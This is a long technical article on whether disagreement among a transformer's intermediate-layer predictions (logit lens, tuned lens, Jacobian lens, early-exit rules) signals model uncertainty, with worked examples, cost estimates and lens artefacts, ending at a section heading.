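# Disagreement between transformer layers as a signal of model uncertainty

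## How a prediction forms across layers, and how uncertainty is judged

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, process text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Normally only the last layer's result becomes the output, but a little extra arithmetic can turn each earlier layer's result into a prediction too, and these predictions often differ. *Layer disagreement* means any measured difference between what a model's layers predict or represent for the same token (a word or piece of a word). Some researchers have proposed it as a sign that the model is likely to be wrong, and one that takes little computation to measure. Under this proposal, a user should trust an answer that many layers already predict well before the last one, and doubt an answer on which the layers differ or that appears only in the last few.

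Whether that is good advice depends on what a layer's "prediction" really is, and on what one wants from a measure of uncertainty.

### From tokens to an output

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens so far. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers, called an embedding, which then passes through 48 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

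A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it on:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that arrives at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is that layer's update. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream*. At any depth it is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, and what one layer adds stays unless a later layer subtracts it.

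After the last layer, the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the output matrix, $W_U$. This gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035.

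### Reading a layer before the end

Since the residual stream has the same length at every depth, nothing stops one from putting it through the output matrix early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did so with GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, and named the method the *logit lens*. The algebra is short. Seen from layer $\ell$, the model's real logits are

$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big] W_U$$

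where $L$ is the last layer. The logit lens drops the sum and keeps $\mathrm{Norm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$. It therefore gives the output that the model would have produced if all the remaining layers had added nothing. This is a *latent prediction*.

In GPT-2 the latent predictions mostly made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and by the middle layers the final answer was often among the top few candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", some layers continued with "oreceptor" before the model arrived at "oregressive". One example in *interpreting GPT* is a problem for the proposal. The prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to the last word. GPT-2 correctly supplied "plasma", which a human would find easy, but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

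The post gives two reasons why the logit lens should work. Additive updates tend to keep the vector in the same coordinates from layer to layer, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over one big one. Neither guarantees that it will work, because a model could do the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the logit lens would then output gibberish even though nothing was wrong with the model.

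*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in two open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often returned the *input* token as its top guess in more than half the layers. Even where the readings look sensible, they can be biased towards certain tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average logit-lens distribution at most layers differed from the average final distribution by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differ by only 0.0068 bits. Much of the disagreement between layers that a logit lens shows may therefore come from the lens itself.

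Their remedy is the *tuned lens*, which gives each layer a small trained correction before the output matrix:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the layer's coordinates to those of the final layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the skipped layers add on average. The model stays frozen. Training a full set of corrections took Belrose and colleagues under an hour on one eight-GPU machine. They deliberately trained the corrections to reproduce the model's own final output rather than the right answers, because corrections trained on right answers can learn things that the model has not, and their output would then no longer reflect the model's own prediction. Since this training pushes every layer's reading towards the final one, the disagreement that remains is roughly what a correction of this simple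 form could not remove.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) examined four open models on Wikipedia text and found that what the early layers appeared to predict depended heavily on the choice of lens. Through the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, such as "the", compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Through the logit lens, the early layers showed mostly rare tokens. To check whether the tuned lens itself was producing the pattern, the team retrained it with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common early guess.

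About 80% of those frequent-word guesses had changed by the final layer, so the first layers normally disagree with the last, whether or not the answer is right. The disagreement also varies with the kind of word. Determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. A score that averages disagreement over all layers and words will therefore partly depend on which parts of speech the text contains.

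For questions with fixed options, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options (A, B, C and D, say) usually rise to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and that the later layers then switch between them. Before that point, comparing the layers' answers means little. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which examines fake-news detectors that must reply A or B, likewise reports that the top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word. One way to avoid this problem is to compare only the probabilities of the permitted letters. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024) also balances each layer's latent predictions across the possible answers, because the raw predictions are biased towards particular answers.

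Anthropic introduced a newer method, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It also corrects for changing coordinates, using the average effect that a layer's vector has on the model's later outputs. But it detects words that the model is disposed to produce now or at some later point. For example, while a model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. Two layers can therefore have different Jacobian lens readings even when their next-token predictions agree.

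### Where the proposal came from

The logit lens came out of curiosity about the inside of GPT-2. Research on *early exit* had the more practical aim of saving computation. If a model has already reached its answer to an easy input by layer 4, running the remaining layers is a waste. Those layers can even turn a right answer into a wrong one, which is called overthinking.

Early-exit systems usually make predictions from intermediate layers with *exit classifiers*, small networks attached at those layers. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) describes two ways to train them. In separate training, the main model is trained first, then frozen while the classifiers are trained. In joint training, the model and classifiers are trained together on a weighted sum of the losses at all exits, usually with more weight on the deeper ones. In both cases, the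 basic loss compares each classifier's output with the correct label. An exit classifier differs from a lens because it chooses among a fixed list of classes, learns from correct labels, and, in joint training, changes the main model.

Such a system needs a rule for when to stop. Some systems stop when one classifier's top probability is high enough. Others wait until several consecutive classifiers predict the same class, or until enough classifiers have voted for it. The proposal is closely related to these agreement rules, but it treats continued disagreement near the final layer as a reason to doubt the result.

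An early-exit rule based on agreement between layers succeeds if stopping now gives the same answer as carrying on, but an uncertainty signal has to indicate whether that answer is true. Bajpai and Hanawal sort the inputs of a sentiment task by how confidence in the true class changes across the layers of a BERT model. Roughly 80% are confidently right from the early layers on, and some "confused" ones fluctuate, as expected if disagreement signals uncertainty. On the rest, which they label "fake confidence", the model becomes sure of the wrong class, so agreement between layers does not guard against these errors.

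Disagreement between layers is usually thought to signal uncertainty because hard inputs keep the layers changing their answer for longer, and models get hard inputs wrong more often. Belrose and colleagues tested the first of these claims on Pythia 12B. For each multiple-choice question, they found the *prediction depth*, the layer from which the top answer stays the same to the end. They compared it with how late in training the model had settled on its answer, which served as the measure of difficulty. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they report, from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was lower on eight of them. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same, it was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens.

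A recent version of the idea adds up the changes in the whole latent prediction from one layer to the next, instead of tracking only the top answer. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Trajectory Energy*, found that these shifts, measured in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, grew with the difficulty level on four reasoning benchmarks (rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.66). Comparisons between benchmarks were less reliable, as three of the five models they tried showed smaller shifts on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, than on the much easier school problems of GSM8K. They suspect that a model revises its prediction less on material that resembles its training data, however hard the material is. They also ran the models on reference solutions rather than the models' own attempts, so they measured difficulty, not error.

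Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) report a contrary finding in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* They skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 models, measured how much this changed the later layers' updates, and used the results to calculate how deep in the network the important computation happens. That depth was the same for easy and hard mathematics problems, and for questions with few or many reasoning steps. The second half of the network seemed mostly to refine the probabilities of the current token.

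The two sets of results may be compatible. A hard question might leave two candidates with nearly equal probabilities, so that small adjustments in late layers change the top answer without any extra layers of substantial computation. If so, a late change indicates that the candidates were close, which the final probabilities may well show by themselves.

### What counts as uncertainty

Uncertainty here means the chance that the model's answer is wrong. It has two sources, with different remedies. The first is lack of knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty). A model that never learned the capital of Burkina Faso may spread its probability over several cities, and more training or a search engine would fix this. The second is ambiguity in the question (*aleatoric* uncertainty). If asked for the capital of Georgia, a model that has learned about both the country and the US state may split its probability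 between Tbilisi and Atlanta, and it should ask which Georgia is meant. The final probabilities can look much alike in the two cases. Layer disagreement does not obviously separate them either, since layers can disagree over two good answers as easily as over two bad guesses. Ordinary text often allows several good next words; a dozen can properly follow "She opened the".

The standard signals use only the model's ordinary output and are called *final-layer confidence*. They include the top probability, the margin between the top two probabilities, and the entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. For the three-token example above, the top probability is 0.705, the margin is about 0.45, and the entropy is about 0.71 (with natural logarithms, where the maximum for three tokens is 1.10).

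Researchers mostly compare uncertainty signals by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the confidence score is informative but reversed, with wrong answers tending to score higher than right ones.

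*Calibration* is a separate property. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model answers five questions. Its three right answers have confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and its two wrong ones 0.96 and 0.95. Every right answer ranks above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. Yet the average confidence is 97% and only 60% of the answers are right, so the model is poorly calibrated. If the model instead gave all five answers a confidence of 0.6, calibration over the set would be exact, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because equal scores can't rank right answers above wrong ones.

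Expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) applies it to intermediate layers by comparing the probability each layer gives the model's final answer with whether that answer was right. Most measures of layer disagreement are not probabilities. They can still rank answers, but converting a score into a risk of error requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

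### The competition

Layer disagreement has to be judged against other signals of uncertainty, which differ greatly in the computation, data and access they need. Final-layer confidence needs almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities in the single pass that produces the answer. A *trained probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's internal vectors to predict whether the answer is right, whereas an exit classifier predicts the answer itself. A probe also needs only one pass, but it requires access to the vectors and, usually, a set of marked answers for training. *Repeated sampling* has the model answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it needs at least five generations, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative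 Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026).

Villani and colleagues cast doubt on whether sampling is clearly better than what a single pass can offer. They recorded the entropy at every token of an answer, took the average and the maximum, and placed both on a scale built from earlier answers known to be sound. Across ten models and eight question-answering benchmarks, this score, which uses only the final layer, was statistically indistinguishable from methods that sample many answers. Any other method that needs little compute, including a one-pass signal from the layers, therefore has a strong baseline to beat. The models ranged from one-billion-parameter Llamas to GPT-4.1, which are modest by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not carry over to the strongest systems.

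No single signal works best for every model. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that an attention-based measure worked for the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5, while final-layer confidence did better for InstructBLIP, which compresses the image before passing it to the language model.

The most important baseline for layer disagreement is final-layer confidence, which comes from the same forward pass and requires no access to the model's internals. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) used the logit lens to compute the same uncertainty score at every layer. The scores for sound and hallucinated answers began to separate several layers before the end, so intermediate layers carry a signal about error, but the separation was clearest at the final layer.

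## How layer disagreement is measured, and what it costs

Layer disagreement can refer to several quantities. Some measures compare only the top answer at each layer, some compare the layers' whole probability distributions, and some compare the hidden vectors instead of predictions. Two measures can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders, so it matters which one an experiment used.

An invented example illustrates the differences. A six-layer model answers two multiple-choice questions, X and Y, each with options A, B and C. The table gives the probabilities read from each layer and their Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD, defined below) from the final layer's probabilities.

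| Layer | X: A, B, C | X: JSD to layer 6 (bits) | Y: A, B, C | Y: JSD to layer 6 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .34, .33, .33 | 0.165 | .30, .40, .30 | 0.191 |
| 2 | .45, .30, .25 | 0.098 | .25, .50, .25 | 0.233 |
| 3 | .60, .25, .15 | 0.035 | .20, .65, .15 | 0.291 |
| 4 | .70, .18, .12 | 0.010 | .25, .60, .15 | 0.243 |
| 5 | .78, .13, .09 | 0.0004 | .45, .42, .13 | 0.104 |
| 6 | .80, .12, .08 | 0 | .80, .12, .08 | 0 |

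The model answers A to both questions, X and Y, with a top probability of 0.80, a margin of 0.68 and an entropy of 0.92 bits each time, so no final-layer confidence score can distinguish them. But the earlier layers differ. A ranked highest from the start on X, while B ranked highest through layer 4 on Y.

In the formulas below, $L$ is the number of layers, $p_\ell$ is the latent prediction after layer $\ell$, $\hat y_\ell$ is the top answer in that prediction, and $h_\ell$ is now the hidden vector after layer $\ell$.

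### Comparing top answers

*Internal consistency*, which *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* introduced, is the share of intermediate layers whose top answer equals the final answer:

$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\mathbb{1}\{\hat y_\ell=\hat y_L\}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. X scores 5/5, or 1.0, and Y scores 1/5, or 0.2. The measure gives layer 1 of X, where A leads by 0.34 to 0.33, the same weight as layer 5, where A leads by 0.78 to 0.13. The score expected by chance also depends on the task. Random guesses would match the final answer half the time with two options, but almost never with the whole vocabulary to choose from. A variant gives each layer its own weight, but fitting the weights required 500 held-out examples per dataset.

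In the same notation, prediction depth (the layer from which the top answer stays the same) is

$$\mathrm{PD} = \min\{\ell : \hat y_k = \hat y_L \ \text{for all}\ k \ge \ell\}$$

Prediction depth is 1 for X and 5 for Y, so Y is the more doubtful answer by both measures. But a single odd reading in a late layer is enough to make the measures disagree. If the top answers in the six layers had been A, A, A, A, B, A, internal consistency would be 0.8, much better than Y's, but prediction depth would be 6, worse than Y's.

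Neither measure helps a system that wants to stop early, because both need the final answer. Such a system can use a *patience count*, which records how many times in a row the top answer has stayed the same:

$$c_1 = 0, \qquad c_\ell = \begin{cases} c_{\ell-1}+1 & \text{if } \hat y_\ell = \hat y_{\ell-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model exits when the count reaches a chosen number, called the patience. With a patience of 2, it exits at layer 3 on both questions. For X this gives A, the answer the full model would have given. For Y it gives B, because the first three layers all predicted B, although the model's prediction changed in later layers.

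*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) uses a confidence threshold instead. With the top probability as the score and a threshold of 0.7, the model exits at layer 4 on X, runs to the end on Y, and outputs A for both. With a threshold of 0.6, it exits at layer 3 on both and again outputs B for Y.

### Comparing whole distributions

A top answer says nothing about how narrowly it won. The usual way to compare two full distributions is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

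$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no option in common. For layer 1 of X, the average with the final distribution is (.57, .225, .205), which has an entropy of 1.415 bits. The two distributions have entropies of 1.585 and 0.916 bits, which average 1.250. The divergence is the difference between 1.415 and 1.250, or 0.165 bits.

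Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compute this distance between every layer and the final one. Their *settling depth* is the first layer at which it has fallen to a threshold $g$:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \min\Big\{\ell : \min_{j \le \ell}\, \mathrm{JSD}(p_j, p_L) \le g\Big\}$$

With a threshold of 0.1 bits, X settles at layer 2 and Y at layer 6. Both results are sensitive to small changes in the threshold, since layer 2 of X is at 0.098 bits and layer 5 of Y is at 0.104. If the threshold were 0.11, Y would settle at layer 5.

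Chen and colleagues include the inner minimum to make the definition strict, but it changes nothing, because this running minimum first reaches the threshold at the same layer as the distance does. If a prediction comes close to the final one at layer 10, moves away, and returns at layer 30, its settling depth is still 10. Prediction depth would reflect the move away if the top answer changed along the way.

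A threshold chosen for one setting may be useless in another. Chen and colleagues compare layers over the whole vocabulary and use a threshold of 0.5. In the example, every layer is less than 0.3 bits from the final one, so with a threshold of 0.5 both questions would settle at layer 1. The distances are small because, with only three options, even an undecided layer overlaps a good deal with a confident one. A layer that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would be almost a full bit away from the same final answer. Chen and colleagues then score whole answers by the share of tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of layers.

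The other option is to compare each layer with its neighbour. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *SAKED*, do this for models that describe images, and define a layer's stability as

$$1 - \mathrm{JSD}(p_\ell,\, p_{\ell-1})$$

The divergence between neighbouring layers averages 0.009 bits for X and 0.033 for Y over the five steps in the example, so Y again looks less stable. But almost two-thirds of Y's total comes from the last step. Between layers 1 and 4, Y changes less than X (0.028 bits in total against 0.037), because the model's prediction shifts steadily towards B. A score that used only those layers would rate Y as more stable.

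Comparing neighbouring layers also understates slow change. Layer 1 of X is 0.165 bits from the final layer, but the five steps between them add up to only 0.043 bits. A deeper model may cover the same distance in more, smaller steps, so scores are hard to compare between models of different depth.

The change is also uneven across the network. In vision-language models, *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found large divergences between neighbouring shallow layers and values near zero from about layer 18 to the output. An average over all layers would therefore mostly reflect the shallow ones, where latent predictions are least reliable. Individual tokens can break the pattern. Li and colleagues show a caption by LLaVA-1.5 in which the divergence jumped at around layer 28 when the model produced the hallucinated word "people".

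### Comparing hidden vectors

The remaining measures never turn a vector into a prediction. *Cosine distance* depends only on the angle between two vectors:

$$d(h_a,h_b) = 1 - \frac{h_a \cdot h_b}{\lVert h_a\rVert\,\lVert h_b\rVert}$$

It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, use it to score candidate phrases. They first average the hidden vectors over the tokens of the phrase, separately at each layer, and then compute one of two scores:

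$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=m}^{n-1} d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=m}^{n} d(h_\ell, h_L)$$

The left-hand score compares consecutive middle layers, and the right-hand score compares each of the $N$ middle layers with the last layer. The middle layers run from a third to two-thirds of the way through the model, or layers 10 to 21 in a 32-layer model. Subbalakshmi and colleagues chose that range because earlier research had located factual recall there.

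Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026), in *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, compare every layer with every other. They apply a softmax to the coordinates of each hidden vector and fill a matrix with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences:

$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(h_\ell/\tau), \qquad S_{ij} = \sum_k q_i(k)\,\log\frac{q_i(k)}{q_j(k)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the largest coordinates dominate. $q_\ell$ assigns its "probabilities" to positions in the vector, which don't correspond to words, so it is not a prediction even though the formula contains a softmax. A 32-layer model gives a matrix of 1,024 numbers, with zeros on the diagonal. Each pair of layers appears twice because KL divergence depends on direction. For the probabilities of X, it is 0.74 bits from layer 1 to layer 6 and 0.65 bits the other way. Badash and colleagues use the matrix as input to a trained error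 detector.

The size of a change in a vector doesn't determine whether the prediction changes. For example, a model might have vectors with only two coordinates and answer A if the first is positive and B if it is negative. A move from (3, 0) to (3, 4) is a cosine distance of 0.4, but the answer stays A. A move from (0.1, 10) to (−0.1, 10) is a distance of only 0.0002, but the answer changes to B. A vector can change a lot in ways that don't affect the scores the output matrix produces, and when two options are nearly tied, a tiny change can swap them.

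Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two coordinates with such large variance that they dominate comparisons between layers. Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector is always 100, and the others are around 1 in size. If all the others changed to unrelated values, the cosine distance between the old and new vectors would be only about 0.29, compared with nearly 1 if the large coordinate were left out. A softmax over the coordinates would be distorted even more, because at a temperature of 1 it would put nearly all the weight on the large coordinate.

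There is some experimental evidence that the two kinds of measure can give different results. In *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) shifted the hidden vectors of FLAN-T5 models in a direction meant to make the models follow instructions. The shift worked best in the middle of the network (layer 10 of 24 in the large model) and had little effect in the final layers, even though the ranking of tokens was still changing there. They conclude that the response was already fixed in the hidden vectors while the predictions remained volatile.

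The choice of distance can reverse a result. Chen and colleagues used three distances to compute their late-settling score for answers by GPT-OSS-120B, then correlated each version with accuracy on two mathematics competitions. The correlations were 0.87 on AIME 2025 and 0.90 on HMMT 2025 with JSD, 0.63 and 0.17 with cosine distance between vectors, and −0.70 and 0.41 with KL divergence between predictions. They attribute the KL result to numerical instability. However, they used the same configuration for all three distances, and a threshold that suits JSD, which can't exceed 1 bit, may not suit cosine distance or KL divergence, which has no upper limit. The threshold may therefore explain some of the gap. Each correlation is also based on only five groups of answers, so it can vary widely.

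### What the readings cost

Measures on hidden vectors take almost no extra compute, because the ordinary pass has already produced the vectors. For one token in a 32-layer model of width 4,096, the cosine distances between neighbouring layers take about half a million operations, and a full KL matrix takes around ten million. Latent predictions require far more compute.

A model with roughly the dimensions of Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Its output matrix has 4,096 × 128,000 entries, or about 524 million. Each entry requires one multiplication and one addition, so computing scores for the whole vocabulary from one layer's output takes about 1.05 billion operations. Doing this for the 31 layers before the last takes about 33 billion. An ordinary forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 16 billion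 per token, so reading every layer in full roughly triples the arithmetic.

Each reading takes more computation when the vocabulary is larger. The open models examined in *Silent Dissent* (2026) have vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens, and at the same width, a reading with the largest vocabulary would take twice the computation of one with the smallest. *FlexEE* (2026) points out that in early exit, repeated full-vocabulary readings can use up the time saved by skipping layers.

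Few applications need all of this computation. Scoring only the possible answers reduces it the most. A token's logit is a single dot product between the normalised vector and that token's column of the output matrix, so scoring four answer letters takes four columns instead of 128,000. This cuts the total for all 31 layers from 33 billion operations to about one million.

Open-ended text has no fixed list of answers, but a method can compare layers on a short list of candidate tokens. FlexEE scores the whole vocabulary at one intermediate layer, keeps the top 30 tokens for Llama 2 models or the top 80 for Llama 3, and scores only those at later exits. This works partly because FlexEE trains the intermediate layers to make predictions, which concentrates the likely final answers near the top of the list. An untrained logit lens may need a longer list. For an uncertainty score, it is easier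 to take the list from the final layer after the pass is over, because the model has to score the whole vocabulary there anyway. However, that list would miss any token that led in the middle layers and then dropped out of the final top candidates, and some of these measures are meant to detect such tokens.

Reading the layers at fewer tokens also reduces the added computation. If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and then a one-token answer, the ordinary passes take about 8 trillion operations. Reading all the layers in full at only the answer token adds 33 billion, or 0.4%. Internal consistency is measured this way. A score that needs every generated token, such as the share of late-settling tokens, can't reduce computation this way.

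Reading only some of the layers reduces the computation. Reading every fourth layer takes about a quarter as much, but it locates prediction depth only to within a few layers and misses short-lived changes. In the example, reading only layers 2 and 4 would give Y an internal consistency of 0 instead of 0.2, because the only intermediate layer that chose A is layer 5.

When a model generates text for a single user, the processor usually spends longer fetching weights from memory than multiplying them. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model has to fetch about 16 gigabytes for each token, of which the output matrix accounts for about one. If the software keeps the vectors from all 32 layers and multiplies them by the output matrix together at the end, it still fetches that matrix only once. The arithmetic triples, but the memory traffic barely grows, so the time per token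 should grow much less than the operation count suggests.

An early-exit system can't wait until the end to read all the layers together. If it reads each layer in turn, it may have to fetch the output matrix 31 more times, which would add more than 30 gigabytes of traffic per token. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning in Early-Exit LLMs* (2024) mentions running the next layer while the confidence calculation for the previous one is still going on, which hides some of the delay but doesn't remove the work. The advantage of waiting also shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because it then fetches each weight once for the whole group. Arithmetic becomes the limit, and the extra readings again add their full computing time.

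### Reading faults that look like disagreement

A layer may seem to disagree with the final one only because the lens decodes it inaccurately. The simplest such error is a bias towards one answer regardless of the question. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* found this bias on PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic puzzles about invented creatures. The logit lens at the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B always gave "True" a probability above 90%, so that layer counts as agreeing with every final answer of "True" and disagreeing with every "False". If several layers have the same bias, internal consistency will be higher for "True" than for "False" whether or not the answers are right.

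The remedy is to balance each layer separately. For every question in the dataset, one computes the layer's probability for "True" as a share of its total for "True" and "False". The median of these shares replaces 0.5 as the layer's cut-off. Suppose a layer's shares for "True" are 0.91, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.98 on four questions. The median is 0.945, so the layer now counts as answering "False" on the first two and "True" on the others. This recovers any information the layer's probabilities carry about the questions.

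Balancing doesn't need labelled answers, but it needs a set of questions, so it can't score a single question unless the cut-offs have been set in advance. It also assumes that half of the answers should be "True", as in the balanced datasets of that experiment. If 80% should be "True", even a layer that ranked every question perfectly would get 30% of them wrong after balancing, and its disagreement with the final layer would be caused by the balancing.

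Internal consistency can also be misleadingly low when ordinary words outrank the permitted answers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* found that the correct letter rarely ranked first in the whole vocabulary before about layer 22 of 32. If some other word ranks first at each of the 21 earlier layers, those layers all disagree with the final answer, and internal consistency can reach at most about 10/31, or 0.32, even on a question that is easy for the model.

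Comparing only the answer letters removes that ceiling, but it can make noise look like a real difference between the options. Suppose an early layer gives A a probability of 0.0002 and B 0.0001, with the rest on unrelated words. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.67 and 0.33, and the layer appears to favour A by a wide margin. It would be sensible to compare only the answer letters and to leave out layers where their combined probability is close to zero.

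Layers can also appear to disagree because their top-ranked tokens are in different languages. If a middle layer ranks the English word "flower" first and the last layer ranks the German "Blume" first, a comparison of tokens counts this as disagreement, although both words mean the same thing. In *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts an earlier layer's prediction with the final one, worked poorly on non-English tasks. They attributed this to a mismatch between the language of the early prediction and that of the final output, and addressed it by skipping a set of bottom layers whose content isn't tied to a language. For multiple-choice questions, comparing only the answer letters avoids most of the problem.

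Some architectures give unstable readings throughout. FLAN-T5 has an encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that generates the reply, and every decoder layer takes input from the encoder. Sun and colleagues tracked "lacking", a word that the prompt required, in the large version of the model. Its rank at successive even-numbered decoder layers was 192nd, 852nd, 4,134th and 5,585th. It then rose to 108th by layer 20, fell to 180th at layer 22, and reached 5th at the last layer. They attribute these swings to the repeated input from the encoder and note that T5's intermediate layers never learned to predict the next token.

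In the reported figures for the same token, "lacking", JSD from the final layer is smallest at layer 2 (0.0016) and largest at layer 22 (0.0266), though the token's rank is nearly the same at both. With a threshold of 0.1, the token would have counted as settled at the earliest layer listed, while its rank was still changing by thousands of places. In this kind of model, a low JSD is not evidence that the prediction has formed.

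### What a better lens fixes, and what it may hide

The tuned lens is a more general remedy than balancing or restricting the options, but it requires training and more storage and computation. Belrose and colleagues trained it on about 66 million tokens per model. In the 8-billion-parameter example, its matrices would add about 520 million numbers to store for 31 layers and about a billion operations per token. That is much less computation than a full-vocabulary reading needs, but about a thousand times what scoring four answer letters needs. A lens trained on a base model often works on its fine-tuned versions too. When Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to the chat model Vicuna 13B, its divergence from the model's final output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte of text, and on a set of conversations they found no significant loss.

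The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output, which is a weakness when measuring disagreement. If a layer contains no information about a question, its correction does best by predicting the average final output, so the layer will tend to agree with common answers and disagree with rare ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that the corrections may obscure intermediate steps and make the readings resemble the final output. It also cites evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. The tuned lens can therefore hide real disagreement between layers, although the logit lens can also mislead by showing disagreement that isn't there.

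The Jacobian lens isn't trained to match the final output. Its correction is a matrix $J_\ell$, which holds the average effect of that layer's vector on the final ones:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that this is just the logit lens if $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes the average over 1,000 prompts. Once the matrix is available, applying it takes about as much compute as applying a tuned lens. But its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch from ideas the model is working with to the next token. This switch alone produces a gap between middle and late layers.

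The choice of lens can change a conclusion, probably depending on the model and the task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses in a comparison of how different models process the same prompts, and the results hardly changed. That check used 100 prompts, one random seed and only some of the layers. On the QQP task described earlier, the same replacement turned a negative correlation between prediction depth and difficulty into a strong positive one. A result about layer disagreement is easier to trust if it holds with more than one lens.

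## Theory: whether layers can serve as a committee

Even a perfect lens would not explain why disagreement between layers should be related to error. The usual explanation compares the layers to an *ensemble*, a group of models that learn the same task and pool their predictions. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* calls a language model a "weak-to-strong" ensemble because its residual connections let any layer's output be used in place of the last layer's. If layers did form an ensemble, much older theory would support the proposal, but each result in that theory has conditions, and layers fail most of them.

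### Why disagreement in a real committee reveals error

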